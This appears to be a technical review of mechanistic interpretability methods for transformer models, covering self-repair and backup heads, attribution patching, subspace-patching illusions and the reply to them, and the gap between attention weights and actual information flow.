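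Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards having spares. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They measured each layer's importance on prompts that required factual knowledge. One measure was how much the layer directly added to the logit of the model's top prediction, and the other was how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output from another prompt.

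McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, replacing a layer did less damage than its direct contribution suggested. It should do at least that much, because later layers also lose the replaced layer's output. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers also compensated, because they had been lowering the logit of the top prediction and lowered it less once the attention layer's contribution was gone.

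Copy suppression works in a similar way. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is already predicting. If an earlier head adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and a suppressing head responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the earlier head also removes the suppression it triggered, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The suppressing head compensates by subtracting less, not by taking over the earlier head's function. This fits how the negative name movers oppose the answer less after the knockout. According to Rushing and Nanda, copy suppression explains only part of the backup behavior on the indirect-object task.

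Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text, including a million tokens for the Pythia-1B model. Many heads in later layers showed it in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Part of the effect came from the final layer normalisation. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and no later head or MLP responds, then

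$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Removing a head usually shortens the residual-stream vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, removing the head lowers it by 0.5 before rescaling, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, $S/S'$, is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect.

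Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation compensated for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this as a rough indication. The same change in scale restores only 0.07 when applied to a logit difference of 3.56 instead of the logit of 15.

Later results also suggest that normalisation is not the main cause on tasks like this one. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effect. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation. Their figure doesn't directly contradict the earlier 30%, because they measured a difference between answers and often swapped a signal for its opposite instead of removing it. Such a swap doesn't necessarily shorten the residual-stream vector.

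Individual MLP neurons can also suppress less when a head is removed. Rushing and Nanda removed one late head in Llama-7B and looked at the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer. In over 40% of the cases they examined, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The important neurons changed from prompt to prompt, however. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

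### Backups or heads already at work

Backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, although their name suggests that they act only when another head fails. Rushing and Nanda got these heads to copy names on the indirect-object task by giving them the residual-stream vector that the main name movers read. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the main name movers normally remove it or mark the task as done. Rushing and Nanda connect this with a broader hypothesis, which they call speculative, that each layer acts to correct the remaining errors in the current prediction. They also note that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way, which is evidence against the hypothesis as a general rule.

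Ahmad and colleagues argue that the response is there before any ablation. They asked four models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal from these neurons on a scale $\lambda$. It is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the neurons don't distinguish true from false, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite answer. Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

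$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and the slope $\gamma_r$ is −0.3. The component contributes 0.2 in the normal run and 0.5 when the signal is gone. In an ablation study, this would look like a backup becoming active, although the component follows the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call any component with a negative slope a counterweight, even if its contribution is positive.

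They fitted the lines at three signal strengths and predicted the contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9% of a component's full range. Of the 81 later components the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers had chosen components linked to words about truth and falsity, so we can't assume counterweights are this common in general. The counterweights they found in the indirect-object circuit fit the same account. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers, which fits a gradual response better than a switch.

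The scale also shows why zero ablation can mislead. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. Zero is well outside this range, at $\lambda = -5$ for the true statement and $\lambda = 5$ for the false one. Setting the neuron to zero therefore strongly reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one, although the analyst meant to remove it from both.

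Rushing and Nanda recommend holding layer normalisation fixed, using path patching or avoiding zero ablation. They are less worried about self-repair when the goal is to decide which heads belong in a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so their effects remain visible even if other components partly compensate. The risk of missing a head is greater for borderline heads and for narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete.

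### Finding backups

Testing components one at a time cannot detect some backups. Suppose a model's output is $y = a + b - ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Removing $b$ leaves $y$ at 1, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is $1 - a = 0$, so $b$ looks irrelevant by both measures. But if $a$ has already been removed, removing $b$ takes the output from 1 to 0.

Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads $\mathcal{S}$. A head's score is the increase:

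$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid \mathcal{S}\text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid \mathcal{S}\text{ present})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the average variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability, so the test doesn't require a chosen right and wrong answer. It can also detect a head that raises both names' logits equally, because other words' logits don't rise with them.

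When $\mathcal{S}$ was the three main name movers, a randomly chosen backup outscored a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 66.5%. Measuring effects only after the removal reached 75.8%, because that also picks out heads that were important all along. Gong and colleagues then replaced $\mathcal{S}$ with other sets of three heads whose removal caused similar damage, and the figure fell to about 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The method therefore detects a response to the loss of the main name movers in particular.

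The ranking doesn't exactly match the original list of backups. After the name movers were removed, holding the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by 0.90, while doing the same with the eight documented backups lowered it by 0.57. The documented list may therefore leave out some heads that contribute to the repair, which is plausible because Wang and colleagues describe their selection as arbitrary.

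The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, the scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. An analyst also has to know which heads to remove first. A practical starting point is the heads whose attention patterns and OV matrices suggest that they do the same job.

### When the gradient is nearly flat

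Patching every component separately is expensive in a large model. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an activation $a$ and a metric $L$, the estimate is

$$\hat{I} = (a_{\text{counterfactual}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

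with the gradient taken in the original run. This assumes that the metric keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the counterfactual value. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, show that the assumption often fails for queries and keys, because the softmax is nearly flat when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1.

If only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid function of its score. Suppose its score, measured relative to the other tokens, falls from 6 to −2:

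$$\sigma(6) = 0.998,\qquad \sigma(-2) = 0.119,\qquad \text{estimated change} = -8 \times \sigma'(6) = -0.020$$

The real change in attention is −0.878, about 45 times the estimate. A head that attends almost entirely to one token is therefore especially likely to look unaffected by changes to its queries and keys. The same problem hides heads that ignore a token in the original run but would attend to it in the counterfactual one.

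The correction in AtP\*, their improved method, is to recompute the softmax with the replaced query or key. For a query, this gives new attention weights $A'_j$, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat{I}_Q = \sum_j (A'_j - A_j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_j}$$

The correction computes the change in attention exactly and approximates only its effect on the rest of the model. For a key, it sums the same calculation over every position that can attend to that key. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two more forward passes. In a test on Pythia-12B, many of the effects that the original method missed came from queries and keys that greatly changed the attention weights, and the correction recovered most of these effects.

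AtP\* addresses a second error, which occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose they are 1.0 and −0.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −1.0, the estimated total is zero. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Two of the MLP neurons whose estimates improved most had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects.

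Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to rank components and then testing the highest-ranked ones with real patches. The real patches expose overestimates, but the analyst may never test a component whose effect was underestimated. Even a perfect estimate can't find a dormant backup, because the real patch has no effect either. In the test by Gong and colleagues, the best intact-model method, at 66.5%, was a version of AtP\*.

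### Switching on a dormant pathway

Patching can also make a component look important when the model doesn't normally use it. The risk arises when an analyst replaces an activation only along one direction, $v$, and leaves the rest unchanged:

$$a' = a + \big[v \cdot (a_{\text{counterfactual}} - a)\big]\,v$$

Makelov and colleagues show how such a patch can create an effect by combining two directions that do nothing in normal runs. The first, $v_{\text{dis}}$, is disconnected, meaning that it differs between the prompts but no later component reads it. The second, $v_{\text{dorm}}$, is dormant. It could change the output, but it has the same value in both runs. Patching along either direction alone has no effect. If they are at right angles and $v = (v_{\text{dis}} + v_{\text{dorm}})/\sqrt{2}$, the patch becomes

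$$a' = a + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v_{\text{dis}} \cdot (a_{\text{counterfactual}} - a)\big]\,(v_{\text{dis}} + v_{\text{dorm}})$$

The difference along the disconnected direction now also moves the activation along the dormant one, and the output changes.

A simple example is a network that copies its input. From an input $x$ it computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$. The first value is disconnected because its output weight is 0, and the second is dormant because it is always 0, so only the third carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run on 5. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching $h_3$ would give the same output, but this patch leaves $h_3$ unchanged.

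The direction that Makelov and colleagues trained in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small is a real example. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that makes the model answer as if the first two names had changed places, then tested it on new names and sentence templates. The model's MLPs reduce 3,072 internal values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the internal activation have no effect on the output. The researchers could therefore split the trained direction into a part that affects the layer's output and a part that doesn't.

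| Replaced in the layer 8 MLP | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part the layer passes on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part the layer ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |

Removing the part that the layer doesn't pass on eliminates most of the effect, as the construction predicts. That part also distinguishes the two name orders much more clearly than the part that the layer passes on.

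Makelov and colleagues consider another explanation, that the MLP contains two real pathways whose effects normally cancel. They think this is unlikely because, by their argument, almost any MLP between two communicating components should contain a direction with this effect. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist even if the layer has learned nothing.

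The trained direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Removing the part that the name movers' queries can't read reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, since every earlier component at that position has to write to it. They also recommend supporting a successful patch with evidence about which components write and read the direction.

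### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later components ignore, and that a useful direction may include some of this variation.

The test seems to reject the correct direction for the copying network's $h_3$, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of that direction that the output ignores leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching from 5 into 1 with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

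That result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. The usual procedure rescales it to length one, which gives an output of exactly 5, but the suspicious direction also gives 5 after the same procedure. The network has only one output, so both directions reduce to the same line once the ignored part is removed. The copying network is therefore a poor test of the method for either side. An MLP with 768 outputs doesn't have this problem, because different directions can leave different remainders.

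Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They count how often a patch changes the answer as intended, and regard a rate of 4.2% as a failure. A large percentage change in the logit difference can be trivial if the difference was small to begin with, but here it averaged about 3.5, so that criticism has less force. Their own experiment gave similar success rates, about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Both groups therefore agree that this MLP carries little of the signal, but they disagree about whether a patch that removes nearly half the logit difference would mislead an analyst.

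Makelov and colleagues found stronger effects on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where patches along trained directions often changed the model's answer to that of another fact. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that the MLP doesn't respond to. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so training may have found only a direction that produces one particular answer. This is a serious weakness in the factual-recall experiment, but it doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, which used separate test sentences.

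Counting only changed answers can also hide heads that matter, because a head that moves the model only part of the way toward another answer scores zero. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each layer 8 head separately, none of these directions changed the answer as intended, although a direction in the attention layer's combined output succeeded about 48% of the time. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together stayed below 20%. Both are S-inhibition heads, and restoring either one to the circuit clearly raises the logit difference.

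## Tokens that matter more than their attention suggests

A token that receives almost no attention can still have a large effect on the output. A head can also attend strongly to a token because an earlier head copied information there from another token. The later head's attention plot then shows where it reads the information, but not where the information came from.

### A model of elliptic curves

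*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) compares attention with patching at each position in a small transformer trained on number theory. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. It has finitely many rational solutions if its rank is 0 and infinitely many if its rank is 1. For each prime $p$, the Frobenius trace $a_p$ is $p + 1$ minus the number of solutions modulo $p$. The traces at composite positions follow from those at primes. For example, $a_{26} = a_2 a_{13}$.

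The model has two layers of four heads each. It reads the first 128 traces of a curve, each divided by $2\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the position, and predicts whether the curve's rank is 0 or 1. A classification token at the front gathers information from the other positions, and the model predicts from that token's final vector. Konda trained 50 copies, which classified about 99% of curves correctly, and analyzed the copy whose predictions were most typical.

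In 198 of the 200 first-layer heads, the classification token attended more to prime positions than to composite ones, a coarse pattern that makes sense. To see which positions affect the prediction, Konda ran the model on a rank-1 curve and replaced the residual-stream vector at one position with the vector from a rank-0 curve. The table gives the patching effects averaged over 200 pairs of curves, rescaled so that 1 matches the rank-0 result.

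| Input position | Patch effect | Attention in layer 0, head 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | Under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | Under 0.01 |
| 17 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 9 | 0.016 | Negligible |
| 26 | 0.015 | Negligible |
| 25 | 0.015 | Negligible |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 11 (outside the top ten) | Under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 has the largest effect but receives almost no attention from this head, while position 11 receives the most attention but has a small effect. Konda concludes that attention correctly identifies primes as important but doesn't show which primes matter most.

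### How strong the evidence is

The effects are all small. The ten largest add up to 0.20, so the model seems to combine weak evidence from many positions. The contrast between positions 31 and 11 is about 3% of the gap between the two curves.

A patch effect also depends on how much the two inputs differ. If the model responds roughly linearly to its inputs, then

$$\text{patch effect at } p \approx \frac{s_p\,(x_p^{\text{rank 0}} - x_p^{\text{rank 1}})}{D}$$

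where $x_p$ is the rescaled trace, $s_p$ is the model's sensitivity to it and $D$ is the gap between the two unpatched outputs. A position could rank high because the model relies on it or because the paired curves differ more there.

He, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves*, fitted formulas to the average trace of curves of each rank, which can be used to estimate this difference. For two of the ranges of curves they studied, the rescaled average gap between rank 0 and rank 1 is 0.07 and 0.11 at position 11, and 0.09 and 0.13 at position 31. The gap is only 20 to 26% larger at position 31, but the patch effect there is more than three times as large.

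Chance could account for much of the rest. The rescaled traces of individual curves range from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the difference between two randomly chosen curves has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The average difference over 200 pairs has a standard error of about 0.05, which is around half of the gap. If positions 11 and 31 both had a true effect of 0.02, each measurement would have a standard error of about 0.01, and results of 0.034 and just under 0.01 would not be very surprising. Konda gives no error bars for the patch effects. The results were qualitatively similar in a sample of the other copies, but testing those copies on the same pairs would reproduce the same chance differences.

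The patch ranking also fits poorly with the paper's main finding. Konda found neurons that weight the traces much like the Mestre–Nagao sum, a known method for estimating rank. *Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves* (Bieri, Costa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sum weights each rescaled trace in proportion to $\log(p)/\sqrt{p}$, which is 0.72 at position 11 and 0.62 at position 31. Multiplying these weights by the average gaps predicts almost equal patch effects at the two positions, so a model that computed this sum should not depend much more on position 31.

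The attention column has its own problem, because it covers only one of the model's eight heads. Konda reports that positions 11 and 13 receive the most attention across all layers, but another head could still attend to position 31. It also matters whether the patches changed the input or the output of each layer, and Konda's description fits either:

- If they changed the layer's output, the first layer's heads had already finished reading when the patch took place. The effect of position 31 must then have passed through the second layer's heads, and the table compares it with the wrong head.
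- If they changed the layer's input, the information must have moved in the first layer, because patches in the second layer had an effect only at the classification token. One of the four first-layer heads must then have carried it.

A better test would report every head and change each input by the same amount. Bieri and colleagues do something similar for another type of network. They measure how fast the output changes as each input changes, which gives the sensitivity without the difference between curves.

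A blog post, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, describes a cleaner example of a token mattering more than its attention suggests. A small model receives a memory of bits and an address, and has to output the bit stored at that address. Flipping that bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time. Every flip is the same size, so the size of the change can't explain this difference. With a small memory, one layer clearly attended to the right cell. With a larger one, attention from the final position barely concentrated on the right cell for most addresses, although the model still used the bit stored there. Patching the residual stream showed the bit's value moving across layers toward the output.

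### How a little attention can have a large effect

A source token's direct contribution is its attention weight times a projection, so a token with 1% of the attention and a projection of 60 contributes more than one with 50% of the attention and a projection of 1. *Focus Matters* (2026) looked for this effect in models that process images. The quarter of image tokens that received the least attention influenced the attention output more than their share of attention would suggest, although they did not dominate it.

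The direction of the vector a token writes often matters more than the vector's length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well different measures predict a token's contribution to the output of an attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B. For tokens other than the first, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation. Multiplying the weights by the length of the written vector raised this to 58%, while multiplying them by the vector's alignment with the output raised it to 83%.

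Many small weights can also add up. Suppose a head gives 100 tokens a weight of 0.002 each and writes a vector of length 1 from every one. If $n$ such vectors have weight $w$ and an average cosine similarity of $\rho$ with one another, their sum has length

$$w\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0$, the total length is 0.02. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured an average similarity of about 0.2, which raises the length to 0.09. The group then has as much influence as a single token with 9% of the attention, although every token in it would look blank on a plot. Removing one of these tokens would change almost nothing, so an analyst has to remove them together to see their effect.

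The first token may partly counteract this buildup. Its value vector points slightly away from the others, with a similarity of about −0.2, and shrinking it in layers 2 to 30 made the model steadily worse at predicting text. Fu and colleagues found that setting the first token's value to zero reduced performance only slightly in two other models, so this role's importance may depend on the model or the measure.

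Information can also travel through several heads at once. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how a model combines the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split. Patching the output of one head closed 17% of the gap between two runs, and patching two others together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the sum of the separate effects. Almost all of the effect came from the value vectors at one position. Patching the queries, keys or attention patterns changed very little, so comparing attention plots from the two runs would have revealed almost nothing.

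When several heads attend to the same tokens, each can also mask the effect of ablating the others. In Laya, the question-answering model that Khan and colleagues studied, an option's marker placed more than 30% of its attention on the option's name in 21 heads, and 74.8% in one of them. This overlap may be one reason a head's attention to names did not predict the effect of ablating it.

### Information held at another token

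A head may attend to a position to read information that earlier heads moved there, without using the token itself. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small use such information when they attend to the second "John" and read a signal about where the first "John" was.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a more puzzling case in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. One head in the middle layers mostly attends between places and people, often from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. In a text about a trip to Zambia, 87% of its attention from the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" went to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which has no apparent connection with either country.

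The researchers used QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, or learned directions that often correspond to recognizable concepts. The pair that raised the score most was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". They then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places:

| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
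| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| The other 51 African countries | 0.27 (median) |

This supports the idea that the head attends to "a" when the place doesn't match the Zambia feature there. But the typical country drew much less attention than Ivory Coast, so being a place outside Zambia explains only part of the 0.87.

To find out how the Zambia feature reached "a", Luger and colleagues looked for an earlier token related to Zambia. The only one was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They ranked the model's heads by how much each attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", and found that the top-ranked head writes the same Zambia features that the later head reads. The earlier head thus appears to carry information about Zambia to "a", where that information helps determine the later head's attention.

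The two attention patterns helped the researchers find this route once they knew which feature to look for. But the evidence for the first step is weaker than for the second. Replacing the country tested what happens at "Ivory", but not whether the earlier head is necessary. The researchers also measured how the replacements affected attention, not how they affected the model's predictions.

Punctuation often holds information from the words before it. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They then replaced the activation at the first period in one prompt with the activation from the same place in another. For example, they replaced the activation at the period after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked, "Is Ben purple?"

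In the DeepSeek model, the answers matched the other prompt just over 20% of the time when the period was patched in the earliest layers, about 60% at layer 4 and about 20% after that. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2. In both models, patching the words of the sentence lost most of its effect by about the same layer, which suggests that information moves from the words to the period around that layer. Patching the period had almost no effect in the Gemma model, so an analyst can't assume that every model stores sentences this way.

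In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that commas, articles and other common words carry a surprising amount of context, and that deleting them from prompts lowers test scores. Deletion is weaker evidence than patching because it also makes the text less natural.

### When the other token only guides attention

A necessary connection between two tokens doesn't prove that one stores information from the other. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B short prompts that mention a name and then ask for it. They stopped all the other words in the prompt from attending to the name by setting those attention weights to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the rest. The final position could still attend to the name directly.

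The model then had trouble repeating the name exactly. Almost half the time it gave another name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". He, Liu and colleagues found that the surrounding words rarely contain enough information to recover the name, except for closely related descriptions such as "a physicist" for Einstein. This is evidence against the explanation that those words normally store a copy of the name.

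On two of the five prompt types, the model often gave an entirely wrong answer, and the final position attended much less to the name in the late layers. Restoring only that attention to its original strength corrected almost all of these errors, so the surrounding words on these prompts mainly helped the final position attend to the name. Copying the exact word must depend on something more, because the model could still answer with a different name for the same person after the attention was restored.

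### Attention to earlier layers

Weights that describe how information moves between layers can be misleading too. A design called Attention Residuals replaces the residual stream's plain sum of layer outputs with learned softmax weights $\alpha_i$ over earlier states $h_i$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) studied a 600-million-parameter model that applies this idea to blocks of layers. In each of its 28 layers, the attention and MLP parts each take their own weighted mix of earlier states. On 200 prompts that asked the model to find a value in a short list, Javadov removed one source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer.

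| Source | Average weight, attention part | Cost of removal | Average weight, MLP part | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent finished block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older finished blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the MLP part, the current block's average weight was more than twice the embedding's, but removing the embedding hurt performance five times as much as removing the current block. In the attention part, the ranking by effect of removal roughly matched the ranking by weight, except that the embedding mattered very little.

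Unlike ordinary attention weights, these weights apply to earlier states at the same position, not to different tokens. There is also no value matrix to change what the model reads from each state, so a mismatch can't come from an OV circuit.

Some of the mismatch may come from averaging. Nearly all of the performance drop from removing the embedding in the MLP part came from the first third of the layers. In the first four layers, the only sources are the embedding and the current block, so the embedding may have a much larger weight there than its average of 0.228. The weights were also measured only at the final token on correctly answered prompts, while the removals affected every position on all prompts. Comparing weights and performance drops within each layer and at the same positions would be a fairer test.

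A control experiment showed that such weights can be uninformative. Javadov loaded an ordinary model into the same software with a fixed rule for the weights. The current block received an average weight of 0.84 regardless of the prompt, because the weights did not depend on the input.

### Tracing content back to its origin

An analyst can find where information came from by starting at the position that affects the answer and working backward. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images. Each image was a row of panels, and each panel had a shape and a letter. The model had to answer questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" and gave its answer after a colon.

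The researchers chose pairs of images and questions so that the patched model's answer would show what kind of information the patch had moved. Suppose the original answer is a letter in panel 2 and the counterfactual answer is a letter in panel 4. If the patched model gives the counterfactual letter, the patch copied the answer. If it gives the letter in panel 4 of the original image, the patch copied only the location.

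They first patched the residual stream at every text token and layer. At the colon, layers 23 to 29 carried a location, and layers 30 onward carried the letter. The only earlier token that carried the location was the shape's name, such as "star", in layers 16 to 20.

They then searched for the heads that write the location at the shape's name. Patching the outputs of 16 heads there moved the answer to the counterfactual location in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. When these heads read the image values from the other run, the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases. The shape's name therefore holds information about which panel to read, and the model gets the letter from the image later.

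Next they looked for the heads that carry the location to the colon by patching the values that heads at the colon read. Patching the values of 16 heads moved the answer to the new location in 87.5% of cases. When they patched these values at only one source token at a time, the shape's name moved the answer there in 47.3% of cases, the question mark in 9.9%, and each other token in at most 0.2%.

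In the strongest test, Gandikota and colleagues patched the first group of heads at the shape's name, then gave the result only to the second group in an otherwise unchanged run. The answer moved to the new location in 89.0% of cases. When they kept the patch but let the second group read the original values, the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases. Together, these results show that the information passes from the first group to the second. Patching each group separately could not establish this.

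*All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic in language models, introduced attention-based peeking, which can help show when information moves. The method limits which tokens a position can attend to in chosen layers. If the model depends on a connection only in certain layers, the information probably moves there.

The last step is to change the token where the information seems to have started. In the Zambia example, an analyst could replace "chikumbuso" with the name of a nonprofit from another country. If the proposed route is right, the Zambia feature at "a" should weaken or disappear. Restoring only the earlier head's output at "a" should then bring the feature back.

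## Finding what makes a head attend where it does

Knowing why a head attends to a token often doesn't tell us what effect that attention has, and vice versa. A head may attend to a sink because of a learned bias in its queries, but this doesn't show whether the attention affects the model's answer. An attention knockout can show that the answer depends on one edge without showing why the head attended there.

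Path patching to queries showed that S-inhibition heads such as 8.6 change where the name movers attend, which changes the answer. But this method patches everything a head writes at once. To find out which part of that output affects a name mover's attention, researchers have to break the attention score into smaller pieces.

### What frozen attention leaves out

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which map the steps a model takes on a single prompt. The nodes are mainly features from a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP layers using units that are mostly inactive and often easy to interpret. The edges give the effect of one feature on another. To give each edge a definite weight, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, so that the input to each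 feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features.

Freezing the attention patterns removes the cause of the attention from the graph. When Claude Haiku 3.5 reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it predicts "Sally". The graph shows features at the first "Sally" feeding directly into the prediction. This is correct but leaves out the important step of how the model came to attend to "Sally" rather than another word.

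The graph also shows only part of what the attention caused. An edge between two positions adds up every route through every head, so it doesn't show which heads carried the information. Edge weights are also computed with attention patterns held fixed, although changing a feature in the real model may change those patterns. In another example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by affecting attention patterns, in which case the graph understates its importance.

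Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, called the formation of attention patterns the core remaining problem. They tried training matched pairs of features, so that each feature in a head's queries would interact with only one feature in its keys. With the simplest kind of feature, they couldn't reproduce the patterns accurately while keeping the number of active features small. About a thousand features related to induction accounted for nearly all of the reproduced patterns, however many features they added.

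### Splitting a score into pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, which also produced the Zambia example. The method starts with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few learned directions. It then multiplies out the attention score using these sums, without training a new model of the attention pattern.

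Write the vector at the destination as $x_i = \sum_a \alpha_a f_a + r_i$ and the vector at the source as $x_j = \sum_b \beta_b f_b + r_j$. Each $f$ is a feature's direction, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the features, and $r$ collects a constant bias and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and leaving aside the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score before softmax is

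$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_{a,b}\alpha_a\beta_b\,f_a^\top W_{QK}f_b + \sum_a \alpha_a f_a^\top W_{QK}r_j + \sum_b \beta_b\,r_i^\top W_{QK}f_b + r_i^\top W_{QK}r_j$$

Every term in the first sum belongs to one pair of features. The expansion is exact but can be long. With 50 active features and one remainder on each side, it has 51 × 51 = 2,601 terms. Kamath and colleagues sort them by size and read the largest. Many newer models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. The matrix between two features then changes with the distance between their positions, so the features alone don't explain the score.

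QK attribution explains a head's score, but not what the head did with the resulting attention. For that, Kamath and colleagues calculate head loadings, which divide an edge of the attribution graph among the heads that carry it. If a source feature has strength $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature in the next layer has strength $a_t$ and direction $v_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^\top O_h V_h\,v_s\big)\times A^h_{ts}$$

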